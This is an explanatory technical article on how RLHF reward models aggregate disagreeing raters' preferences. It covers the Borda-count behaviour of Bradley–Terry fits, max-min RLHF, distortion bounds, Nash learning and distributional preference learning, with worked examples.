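# Learning from Users Who Disagree: Distributional Preference Learning, Personalised Reward Models and Max-Min RLHF

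## What does it mean to train a language model on the preferences of many people?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last revised in September 2026, Lambert (2025) treats a 2017 project as the field's main reference point. In that project, people compared clips of play by programs learning Atari games. ChatGPT made the method famous at the end of 2022.

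Standard RLHF pools the choices made by many people, called raters, and fits a single scoring function to those choices, as if they all came from one slightly inconsistent person. But raters have different preferences. Distributional preference learning, personalised reward models and max-min RLHF are three ways to handle these differences, and each changes a different part of standard RLHF.

### The standard recipe

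After its first training, a language model can only continue text. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with similar questions. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed. The resulting model is called the reference policy, where a policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

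The model then generates several responses to each prompt, and raters say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, 40 contractors did this for about 33,000 prompts. Some interfaces let raters mark how strong a preference is, for instance on an eight-step scale, but developers usually reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. Each judgment becomes a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that developers combine these comparisons anonymously, so the model trained on them never receives the rater's identity, even though it affects the data.

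That model is the reward model. It takes a prompt x and a response and returns one number, the reward r. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a small layer that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

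The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If a's reward is 1 higher than b's, a wins with probability σ(1), about 73%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 105 and 104, so adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change how well they fit the data. A reward of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own, and it cannot be compared with a 4 from another reward model without a convention for where zero lies.

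Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood: they look for the scores under which the choices that raters actually made are most probable. In practice this means minimising the loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))],

where E stands for the average over all the comparisons. Take a pair with a reward gap of 1. If the rater chose the higher-scoring response, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose the other, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together. When many raters have judged the same pair, and the model is flexible enough, these pushes balance at the gap whose predicted win rate equals the observed one.

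The last step trains the policy π, starting from the reference policy π₀, to produce responses with high rewards:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x))

Here y is a response that the policy generates. The second term is the KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β controls how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing odd texts on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or keep giving the same high-scoring answer.

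The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy gives responses a and b equally often, and a's reward is 1 higher. The odds of the best policy giving a rather than b are about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. A modest gap in reward can therefore make one response nearly certain if the developer sets β low enough.

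Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the free constant in the reward does not affect the best policy, even when the constant differs between prompts.

Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several stages in a model's later training, alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. Many of the comparisons in openly published recipes also come from AI models, although he says the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Preference training now mainly affects style and subtle qualities that are hard to quantify, and people have little reason to agree about either.

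### Why raters disagree

Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and the researchers themselves. They found that raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. This is reassuring about average quality, but the researchers acknowledged that it leaves open what happens on prompts where people want different things.

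Such prompts are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. They found diverging preferences in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures exclude pairs where every rater called a tie or had only a slight preference. They then sorted samples of the disagreements by cause and concluded that more than 75% involved factors such as the length or complexity of a response, or an ambiguous prompt. The sorting depended on the judgment of three of the researchers, who read the examples and agreed moderately with one another (a Cohen's κ of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Still, the conclusion fits older research on text annotation, reviewed in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), that had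 traced disagreement to ambiguity, subjective interpretation and plural values as well as to mistakes.

Disagreement in preference data can come from random error, different tastes, different values, or different instructions or criteria. It helps to separate these sources, which all look the same in a table of wins and losses.

The Bradley–Terry model most naturally fits random error, as when a rater skims, clicks the wrong button or misses a mistake. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group of integers, and a response offered the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who knew little number theory could easily miss that. If errors are independent, asking more people should cancel them out, and to some extent it does. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early use of RLHF on summaries, two raters agreed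 72% of the time, where coin-tossing would give 50%. Taking the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%. The researchers themselves agreed on roughly 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion may have exposed oversights, but it may also have led the researchers to settle on a common standard, which is different from correcting errors.

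People with different tastes can disagree about which response is better without anyone making a mistake. MultiPref includes two model responses to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one that goes through the considerations in 356 words and one that answers in 53. Some people prefer the detail, while others want a quick answer. Zhang and colleagues found that length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements they examined and 44% of those in HelpSteer2 (a disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages for different causes overlap). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between noise in the labels and ambiguity in the preferences, using the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy.

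Differences in raters' values show up most clearly when a model might refuse a request. One MultiPref prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected the idea, and the other began to list some. A rater's choice between them depends on what she thinks people may do to animals. She may think a rater who chooses the other response is wrong, whereas a rater who likes long answers merely seems different to her. The line between values and taste is not sharp, since a very cautious reply can seem responsible to one person and tiresome to another.

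Even a single rater can prefer different responses under different instructions or criteria. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one. Given a dangerous request, a rater may prefer a detailed answer under the first instruction and a refusal under the second. Once a developer merges the two parts, the data no longer shows which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. An ambiguous prompt has a similar effect. Told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one model described itself as a robust and scalable server, while another printed a database command line and waited for input. Raters who read the task differently were in effect using different criteria.

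### What a 60–40 split can hide

Suppose 100 people compare the long necklace answer with the short one, and 60 choose the long one. They might all be undecided, each picking the long answer 60% of the time if asked repeatedly. Or they might all be decided, with 60 who would always pick the long answer and 40 who never would. Many mixtures are also possible. For example, if half the raters pick the long answer 90% of the time and the other half pick it 30% of the time, the total is again 60%.

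Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the pooled preference as a weighted sum over groups of raters:

P(a beats b) = Σ η(u) · P(a beats b | group u)

The weight η(u) is the probability that a given piece of feedback comes from group u. The overall preference probability is 0.6 for both the undecided population (1 × 0.6) and the decided one (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0). A single reward model is fitted only to this overall probability, the left-hand side of the equation, so it learns the same reward gap for this pair in both cases, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

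With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, that gap makes the best policy under the formula above give the long answer about 98% of the time. This is a small loss to anyone in the undecided population, because everybody there leans towards the long answer, but in the decided population 40 people almost always receive an answer they would never have chosen.

More anonymous comparisons of this pair, even a million, would only measure the 60% more precisely, without distinguishing the two populations. Asking the same person twice would help, because the two answers would match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) in the undecided population but always in the decided one. That test requires a record of which answers came from the same person. Some developers discard even the 60% by merging the labels by majority vote, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard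 practice. A narrow split then enters the training data as a plain win.

### Three responses

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which keeps the anonymous comparisons but trains the reward model to give each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. The necklace answers might have similar average scores, but a wide spread would indicate that something outside the prompt and the response affects how people judge them.

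A personalised reward model has an extra input that represents the user, so it can give the same long answer a high score for one person and a low score for another. Developers can then use those scores to fit the language model's behaviour to each person.

Max-min RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues, fits a reward function to each group of raters. It then trains one policy for everybody, chosen to maximise the expected reward of the worst-served group. A policy that always gave the long necklace answer would score badly, because the people who want the short one would never get it.

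| Method | What the reward model outputs | Does training need rater identities? | Policies that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | One score for each response | No | One |
| Distributional preference learning | A distribution of scores for each response | No | One |
| Personalised reward model | A score for each response and user | Yes, at least a record of which comparisons came from the same person | One for each user, or one that takes the user as an input |
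| Max-min RLHF | A score for each response and group | It needs groups of raters, which an algorithm can infer | One |

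## What does a single reward model learn when raters disagree?

The necklace example had only two responses, so the fitted reward could match the raters' split exactly. With three or more, there may be no set of scores that matches every split, and the fit can only approximate them. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. That order depends on how often raters prefer one response to another, and depends little on how much the difference matters to them.

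### Hidden context

The utility u(a, z) is how much response a is worth when the hidden context is z. If raters differ only in their preferences, z is the rater, but it can also include the instruction she was following or a random error in her judgment.

For a given z, the response with the higher utility wins, and a tie goes to either side with equal probability. Over many comparisons the developer can observe only the win rate

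p(a, b) = the probability, over z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the probability of a tie.

The value of p(a, b) depends only on which of a and b has the higher utility for each rater. If the gap between one rater's two utilities became a thousand times larger, p(a, b) would stay the same.

A natural standard of comparison is the expected utility ū(a), the average of u(a, z) over z. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters gave numerical ratings on a common scale, and the developer fitted scores to them by least squares, the scores would converge to ū(a) whatever the hidden context. But anonymous comparisons do not in general contain enough information even to rank the alternatives by expected utility.

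### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

In an election under Borda's rule, a voter who ranks three candidates gives two points to the top one, one point to the next and none to the last. A candidate's points from each voter equal the number of rivals that the voter ranks below it. Adding up the points therefore gives the same order as averaging the candidate's win rates:

Borda(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, c)

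The sum runs over all n responses c, and a response's comparison with itself counts as ½.

The link with reward models takes a few lines to prove. Assume unlimited comparisons, every pair compared equally often, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so it is lowest where its derivative with respect to every score is zero. For the score of a, that condition is

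Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

The left side is the total of the win rates that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the total of its actual win rates. These totals must match for every response, even if the fit mispredicts individual pairs.

Let f(t) = (1/n) Σ σ(t − r(c)) be the average win rate that the model predicts for a response with score t. The condition becomes f(r(a)) = Borda(a). Since σ is increasing, f is too, so the scores must rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts. If some response never loses, its best-fitting score is infinite. Developers can prevent this by penalising large scores, which adds another increasing term to f and keeps the ranking the same.

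This short version of the proof comes from *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that traces the central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry. All three assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. The result matters in RLHF because it holds even when the model is false and the raters really disagree.

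Real reward models are trained on few comparisons of any one pair and share their parameters across many prompts, so they follow the Borda count only approximately. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how closely in a simulation where each option was a number *a* between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every rater valued the option at *a*. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued it at 2*a* and half at 0. The expected utility is therefore *a* throughout, but the Borda count drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 where the disagreement starts. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

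### Strong preferences count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order agrees with expected utility for some kinds of hidden context. This holds when raters' departures from the average, u(a, z) − ū(a), are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, provided that distribution also meets a mild condition on its shape. Each response's utility is then its average plus the same kind of noise, so of any two responses, the one with the higher average wins more often against any rival. Careless clicks fit this description fairly well, but differences in values usually do not, because people who agree about a harmless reply may disagree strongly about a refusal.

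Another of their results shows what happens in general:

Borda(a) = E[F(u(a, z))], averaging over z

Here F turns a rater's utility for a into a percentile, which is the share of responses she values less than a plus half the share she values equally. Expected utility averages the raters' utilities, whereas the Borda count first replaces each utility with its percentile among that rater's own utilities. A rater who slightly prefers her favourite and a rater who urgently needs hers therefore both give their favourite the top percentile.

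Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they would rather see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, or other content. Suppose that 80% of users come from high-income families. To them, the grant information is worth 0 and the other content 1. To the remaining 20%, the grant information is worth 10 and the other content 0. The expected utilities are

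grant information: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2
other content: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

On average, the grant information is worth two and a half times as much as the other content. But the other content wins 80% of the comparisons, so its fitted reward is higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy produces the two equally often, the optimal policy produces the other content about a million times (4¹⁰) as often as the grant information. If the grant information were worth only 3 to low-income students, the other content would be worth more on average, but the comparisons would be the same.

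Discounting strong preferences can be reasonable. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system giving full weight to intensity would cater to whoever had the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. In the college example, the strong preference comes from need, but a reward model trained on comparisons cannot distinguish need from fanaticism.

### A third response can reverse the order of two others

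Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Sixty per cent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A's average win rate against its two rivals is 60%, B's is 70% and C's is 20%, so B has the highest Borda count and the highest fitted reward. Yet 60% of raters prefer A to B. Solving the equations for the fitted scores puts B about 0.3 above A, and A about 1.2 above C, with these predictions:

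| Pair | Actual win rate | Win rate predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model matches each response's total (A's is 120% in both columns) but predicts the wrong winner between A and B. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response equal probability, the best policy produces B about 21 times as often as A. If the developer removes C and fits the scores again, only the 60–40 split between A and B remains, and the best policy produces A about 58 times as often as B. This reversal happens even though no rater has changed her mind about A and B or ever preferred C to B.

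In practice a language model generates the candidates, so how often C appears depends on that model. If the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, and A and B are equally common, B scores higher than A whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to produce many near-copies of an answer, with different wording or order. Enough paraphrases of C could therefore put B above A.

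Choosing B is still defensible, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority, and mention the standard complaint that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case that is harder to defend. Suppose 60% of raters value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. Raters prefer a to each of the other responses by 60% to 40%, and its expected utility is 6, against 2.8 for b. Majority rule and expected utility both favour a, but b gets the higher reward because it has the higher Borda count, 0.60 to 0.57.

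Merging the labels by majority vote before training changes the voting rule. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the fitted reward model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first, and this changes which response the policy will learn to give. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training commits developers to a voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. Under the Borda count, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

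### What a small group loses

Chakraborty and colleagues approach the problem from the side of the group that loses. They call their theorem an impossibility result, though it is really a lower bound on how badly standard RLHF serves a group. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = φ · ψ(x, y), where ψ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and response and φ is a list of weights. Let φ* be the weights that fit the pooled comparisons and φ(u) the weights that fit group u alone. Their Lemma 1 is

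‖φ* − φ(u)‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. D is the maximum length of the feature list ψ, and η(u) is the group's share of the feedback. ε measures how distinctive the group is. It is the distance between the preferences of u and those of some comparison group j, minus the largest distance from j to any group other than u. The lemma applies only if ε is positive. With two groups, the subtracted part is zero, and for a single pair of responses ε is the difference between the two groups' win rates. If everyone in one group prefers the long necklace answer and everyone in the other prefers the short one, ε is 1.

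The proof has two steps. First, the pooled win rate is a weighted average of the groups' win rates, so with two groups it differs from group u's by exactly ε(1 − η(u)). Second, in the Bradley–Terry model, changing the reward model's weights changes a win rate by at most 4D times the size of the change, so a large difference in win rates requires a large difference in weights. The proof assumes that some reward function reproduces the pooled win rates exactly, which is not always possible, as responses A, B and C show.

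Theorem 1 turns the difference in weights into a loss for the group. Take the RLHF objective and score it with group u's own reward. The group's loss is the best value that any policy could reach on this objective minus the value reached by the policy trained on pooled data. The published bound is

loss ≥ [λ / (64 β² L)] · ε(1 − η(u)) / D²

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features. If some change in the weights would leave every reward unchanged, λ is zero and the bound is vacuous. L equals 1/c, where every response has probability at least c.

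The published proof does not support this formula. It shows that the loss is at least some multiple of ‖φ* − φ(u)‖², then substitutes Lemma 1. Squaring the lemma's bound gives ε²(1 − η(u))², but the next line has ε(1 − η(u)). Both ε and 1 − η(u) lie between 0 and 1, so the square is smaller and the supported bound is weaker. For ε = 0.5 and a group that supplies 20% of the feedback, the factor is 0.16 instead of 0.4. L should be squared too, for a similar reason. The bound is also very loose for language models, because they give most possible texts a tiny probability, which makes L enormous.

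It is still true that a group's loss grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive, and for a single pair of responses we can check this without the bound. The formula for the best policy implies that the group's loss is exactly β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the group's own best policy. Suppose the majority chooses the long necklace answer 80% of the time and the minority 20%, β is 1, and the reference policy gives both answers equally often. The minority's loss is then 0.22 if the groups are the same size, 0.54 if the majority is four times as large, and 0.69 if it is ten times as large.

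Some of this loss comes from using only one policy, since no single policy could be best for both groups. But pooling can also hurt a group even when the groups want compatible things. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. The majority, 80% of the raters, wanted positive reviews and cared little about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and cared little about sentiment. A short positive review would have satisfied both groups. Training on a single reward produced reviews that were very positive but longer than the minority wanted.

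In a larger experiment they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users. One group preferred answers that an elementary-school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. Chakraborty and colleagues changed the ratio between the groups in the training data and measured how often a single reward model picked the response that each group preferred:

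| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the drop in minority accuracy has already happened at a ratio of 2:1, where the model does slightly worse than chance for the minority. Accuracy for the majority rises only a little. The totals weight the two groups equally, so they show the decline. But a developer who tested the 10:1 model on users in the same 10:1 mix would measure an accuracy of about 0.69, the same as for the balanced model, and would miss the minority's loss. The users are simulated and have deliberately opposed tastes, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real populations.

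### Does one policy at least serve users well on average?

A developer might accept some loss to a minority if users as a whole did well. The usual argument for judging a policy by average utility comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates it with three assumptions. Individuals and society both have consistent preferences over gambles, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Together, these imply that society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. The most disputed part of the argument is that it needs a common scale for adding up different people's utilities.

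Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a training method can fall short of this standard. They define its distortion as

distortion = the largest possible value of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the trained policy)

where the largest value is taken over all populations of users, with unlimited data. A method with distortion 1 always does as well as possible on average. A method with distortion 3 may, for some population, deliver only a third of the achievable utility.

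Their model puts every user's utilities between 0 and 1 and makes each user's choices random. A user chooses a over b with probability σ(s(u(a) − u(b))), where s measures how sharply choices respond to utility. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) At s = 5, a user who values a at 1 and b at 0 chooses a 99.3% of the time, while a user whose utilities differ by only 0.1 chooses her favourite 62% of the time. Win rates now carry some information about how strong preferences are, because users with weaker preferences choose less consistently.

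Dividing the utilities in the college example by 10 puts them on the required scale. At s = 5, high-income users then choose the other content 62% of the time and low-income users choose the grant information 99.3% of the time. The 80–20 split becomes a near tie, with 49.9% for the other content. This is much better than a million to one against the grant information, but a near tie still undervalues it, because it is worth two and a half times as much as the other content.

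Gölz and colleagues build their lower bound from a population of this kind. A small minority values one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and all the others at some small amount. They choose the group sizes so that every win rate is exactly 50%. The comparisons are then indistinguishable from coin tosses, and with many responses available no method can find the special one except by luck. If each user supplies only one comparison, every method must therefore have a distortion of at least

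(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

The formula comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A small difference in utility changes a user's choice probability by s/4 per unit, or 1.25 at s = 5. A difference of a whole unit changes it by only σ(5) − ½, or 0.493, because the curve flattens. The unavoidable distortion at s = 5 is the ratio of these two numbers, 2.53. With several comparisons per user, a method could in principle do better by using the links between one person's answers, but the bound still applies to standard RLHF.

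Without a KL penalty, RLHF gives the response with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is always greater than the unavoidable minimum but at most the square of that minimum, a bound of about 6.4 at s = 5. For large s, its distortion is at least about s, twice the minimum. The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by a Bradley–Terry fit to users' votes, so its top model could be considerably less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

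When the policy has to stay near its starting point, RLHF can do far worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, illustrated here with s = 5. Let 97% of users value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while 3% value b at 1 and the others at 0. Response c is by far the best on average, but the reference policy almost never produces it, and the KL limit prevents the trained policy from moving far towards it. That leaves a, with an average utility of 0.19, and b, with 0.03. In a direct comparison, 71% of users would choose a. But suppose c is 150 times as common as a or b among the responses that raters compare. The rewards for a and b then depend almost entirely on comparisons with c, which b wins 3.6% of the time and a only 3.2%, because a few users strongly prefer b to c. RLHF therefore gives b the higher reward and moves the policy towards it, losing more than five-sixths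 of the available utility. The possible loss grows exponentially with s, and it has no limit if the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently.

This example depends on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the reference policy produces. Developers mostly avoid this mismatch when they collect comparisons of their own model's responses, but not when they reuse comparisons of other models' responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match.

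Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by doing without scores. Its developers train a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts how often people prefer one to the other, so it can record that 60% prefer A to B whatever happens with C. They then set up a game between two policies, in which each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to its opponent's. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) writes the objective as

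maximise over π₁, minimise over π₂: E[P(y₁ beats y₂)], with y₁ from π₁ and y₂ from π₂

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time on average. In the example with A, B and C, it always gives A, which beats both B and C. If most people instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no response beats both of the others, so the equilibrium policy must vary its answers. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this happens whenever no response has a majority against each of the others. Voting theorists call the rule of choosing this equilibrium maximal lotteries.

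Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, 2.53 at s = 5, with or without a KL limit and however the developer chooses the pairs. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. At s = 5, a policy's win rate against another is at most one half plus 1.25 times its own average utility minus 0.493 times the other's. The highest average utility can therefore be at most 2.53 times the equilibrium policy's. The proof for RLHF uses a similar step twice, so its bound is the square of this one.

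The guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't establish how RLHF and Nash learning compare on ordinary data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a text summarisation experiment in which a model trained by Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained by RLHF. This is a moderate advantage, measured in wins rather than utility, and people disagree less about summaries than about values. Nash learning is also harder to run, because the developer has to solve a game instead of minimising a loss.

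A policy can do well on average and still serve one group badly. When 60 people want the long necklace answer and 40 want the short one, Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives the long one. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore looks for a policy that meets the optimal bound within each of several groups at once, using information about a chatbot's user from settings or past conversations. Training a separate policy for each group does not work if the groups overlap, because only one policy at a time can serve a user who belongs to two groups.

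## How does distributional preference learning represent disagreement?

Distributional preference learning (DPL) predicts a distribution of scores for each response. This distribution should describe how the response's utility varies with the hidden context, for example between raters or between instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions, one with a normal distribution and one with a fixed set of score levels.

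If raters disagree about a response, its distribution should stay wide no matter how many comparisons the developer collects, because its spread does not represent uncertainty from limited data.

### The mean-and-variance version

In this version, the reward model outputs a mean μ(a) and a variance v(a) for each response a, and these define a normal distribution. To predict a comparison, the model treats the two scores as independent draws from the two distributions, and the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance v(a) + v(b). The loss for a comparison that a won is therefore

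loss = −log Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(v(a) + v(b)) )

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below t. The top of the fraction is a's average advantage, and the bottom is the combined standard deviation. Widening either distribution moves the predicted win rate towards 50%.

Suppose response A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap is 0.5 and the combined deviation is about 1.005, so raters should pick A 69% of the time. The loss is 0.37 if a rater picks A and 1.17 if she picks B.

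*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) traces this idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work of 1927. The Bradley–Terry model gives every response the same amount of noise, so it can only represent disagreement by moving two scores closer together, whereas DPL can also widen a response's score distribution.

A single split between two responses does not show whether their mean scores are close or their distributions are wide. A 60% win rate requires only that the gap between the means be about a quarter of the combined standard deviation, so a small gap with narrow distributions fits as well as a larger gap with wider ones. Comparing a response with several others gives more information about its spread. In the simulation described earlier, the option at 0.9 was worth 1.8 to half the raters and nothing to the rest, so it won half its comparisons with both the option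 at 0.1 and the option at 0.7. No single score can produce both results, because the option at 0.7 always beats the one at 0.1. A very wide distribution can come close, and DPL learned high variances for the options on which the simulated raters disagreed.

### The categorical version

The categorical version fixes a set of evenly spaced score levels, and the model outputs a probability for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten levels from 0 to 1. The loss for a comparison that a won is

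loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) · p(uⱼ | b) · w(i, j)

where p(uᵢ | a) is the probability that a's score is at level uᵢ, and w(i, j) is 1 if uᵢ is above uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum runs through every combination of levels and adds up the probability that a scores higher, counting ties as half.

A categorical distribution can have two peaks, one for each camp, while a normal distribution has only one. In the earlier example, 60% of raters ranked three responses A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A, and a single reward predicted the wrong winner between A and B. With reward levels 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, categorical DPL can match all three win rates exactly. It puts B at ⅔, C at ⅓, and A at 1 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4. Only A's reward varies, which correctly identifies A as the divisive response.

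We cannot tell from this fit whether A is better than B on average. A's mean is 0.6 and B's is 0.67, but the loss depends only on which level is higher, not by how much. If the top level were worth 2, A's mean would be 1.2 but the predictions would not change. The means therefore depend partly on the developer's choice of levels, and DPL is still subject to the earlier result that comparisons cannot in general rank responses by expected utility.

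### Measuring hidden context

To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r² from regression, where it is the share of variation that the inputs explain:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[v(a)])

Var[μ(a)] is the variance of the mean scores across responses, and E[v(a)] is the average variance of each response's score distribution. An r² of 1 means the prompt and response fully determine the score, while 1 − r² is the share of variation that the model attributes to hidden context. If A and B were the whole dataset, the variance of their means would be 0.0625 and their average variance 0.505, so r² would be 0.11.

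Random errors count as hidden context too, so a low r² does not prove that raters have conflicting values. An r² value is also hard to interpret on its own, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the means for one prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, but it can change the variance of the means across prompts, which changes r². It is more useful for comparing models trained in the same way.

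### Choosing by a low quantile

A developer can train a policy on the mean scores, much as in standard RLHF, or use the distributions to be more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest scoring each response by its 0.01 quantile, the value that its score falls below with probability 1%. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations:

A: 1.0 − 2.33 × 1.0 = −1.33
B: 0.5 − 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.27

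A has the higher mean, but B has the higher quantile. With its present spread, A would need a mean of about 2.6 to overtake B under the quantile rule. This rule puts great weight on the extreme tail. No dataset contains enough comparisons of one response to observe its worst 1% directly, so the estimate of that tail depends largely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

### A test with two criteria

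Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, merging its helpfulness and harmlessness parts to hide the criterion from the reward model. At first, the models could still infer the criterion because the prompts in the two parts were so different. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the original criterion, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time. Much of the disagreement is thus artificial and the labels are noisy, but the researchers knew the source of the disagreement and could check whether DPL detected it.

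They fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on each part of the data and on the mixture:

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest r² on the mixture, as expected. But the categorical version's r² for harmlessness alone was 0.53, the same as the other version's r² for the mixture, so no single threshold could identify mixed criteria for both. The categorical loss included a small bonus for spreading out the probabilities, which stabilised training and may have lowered that version's r².

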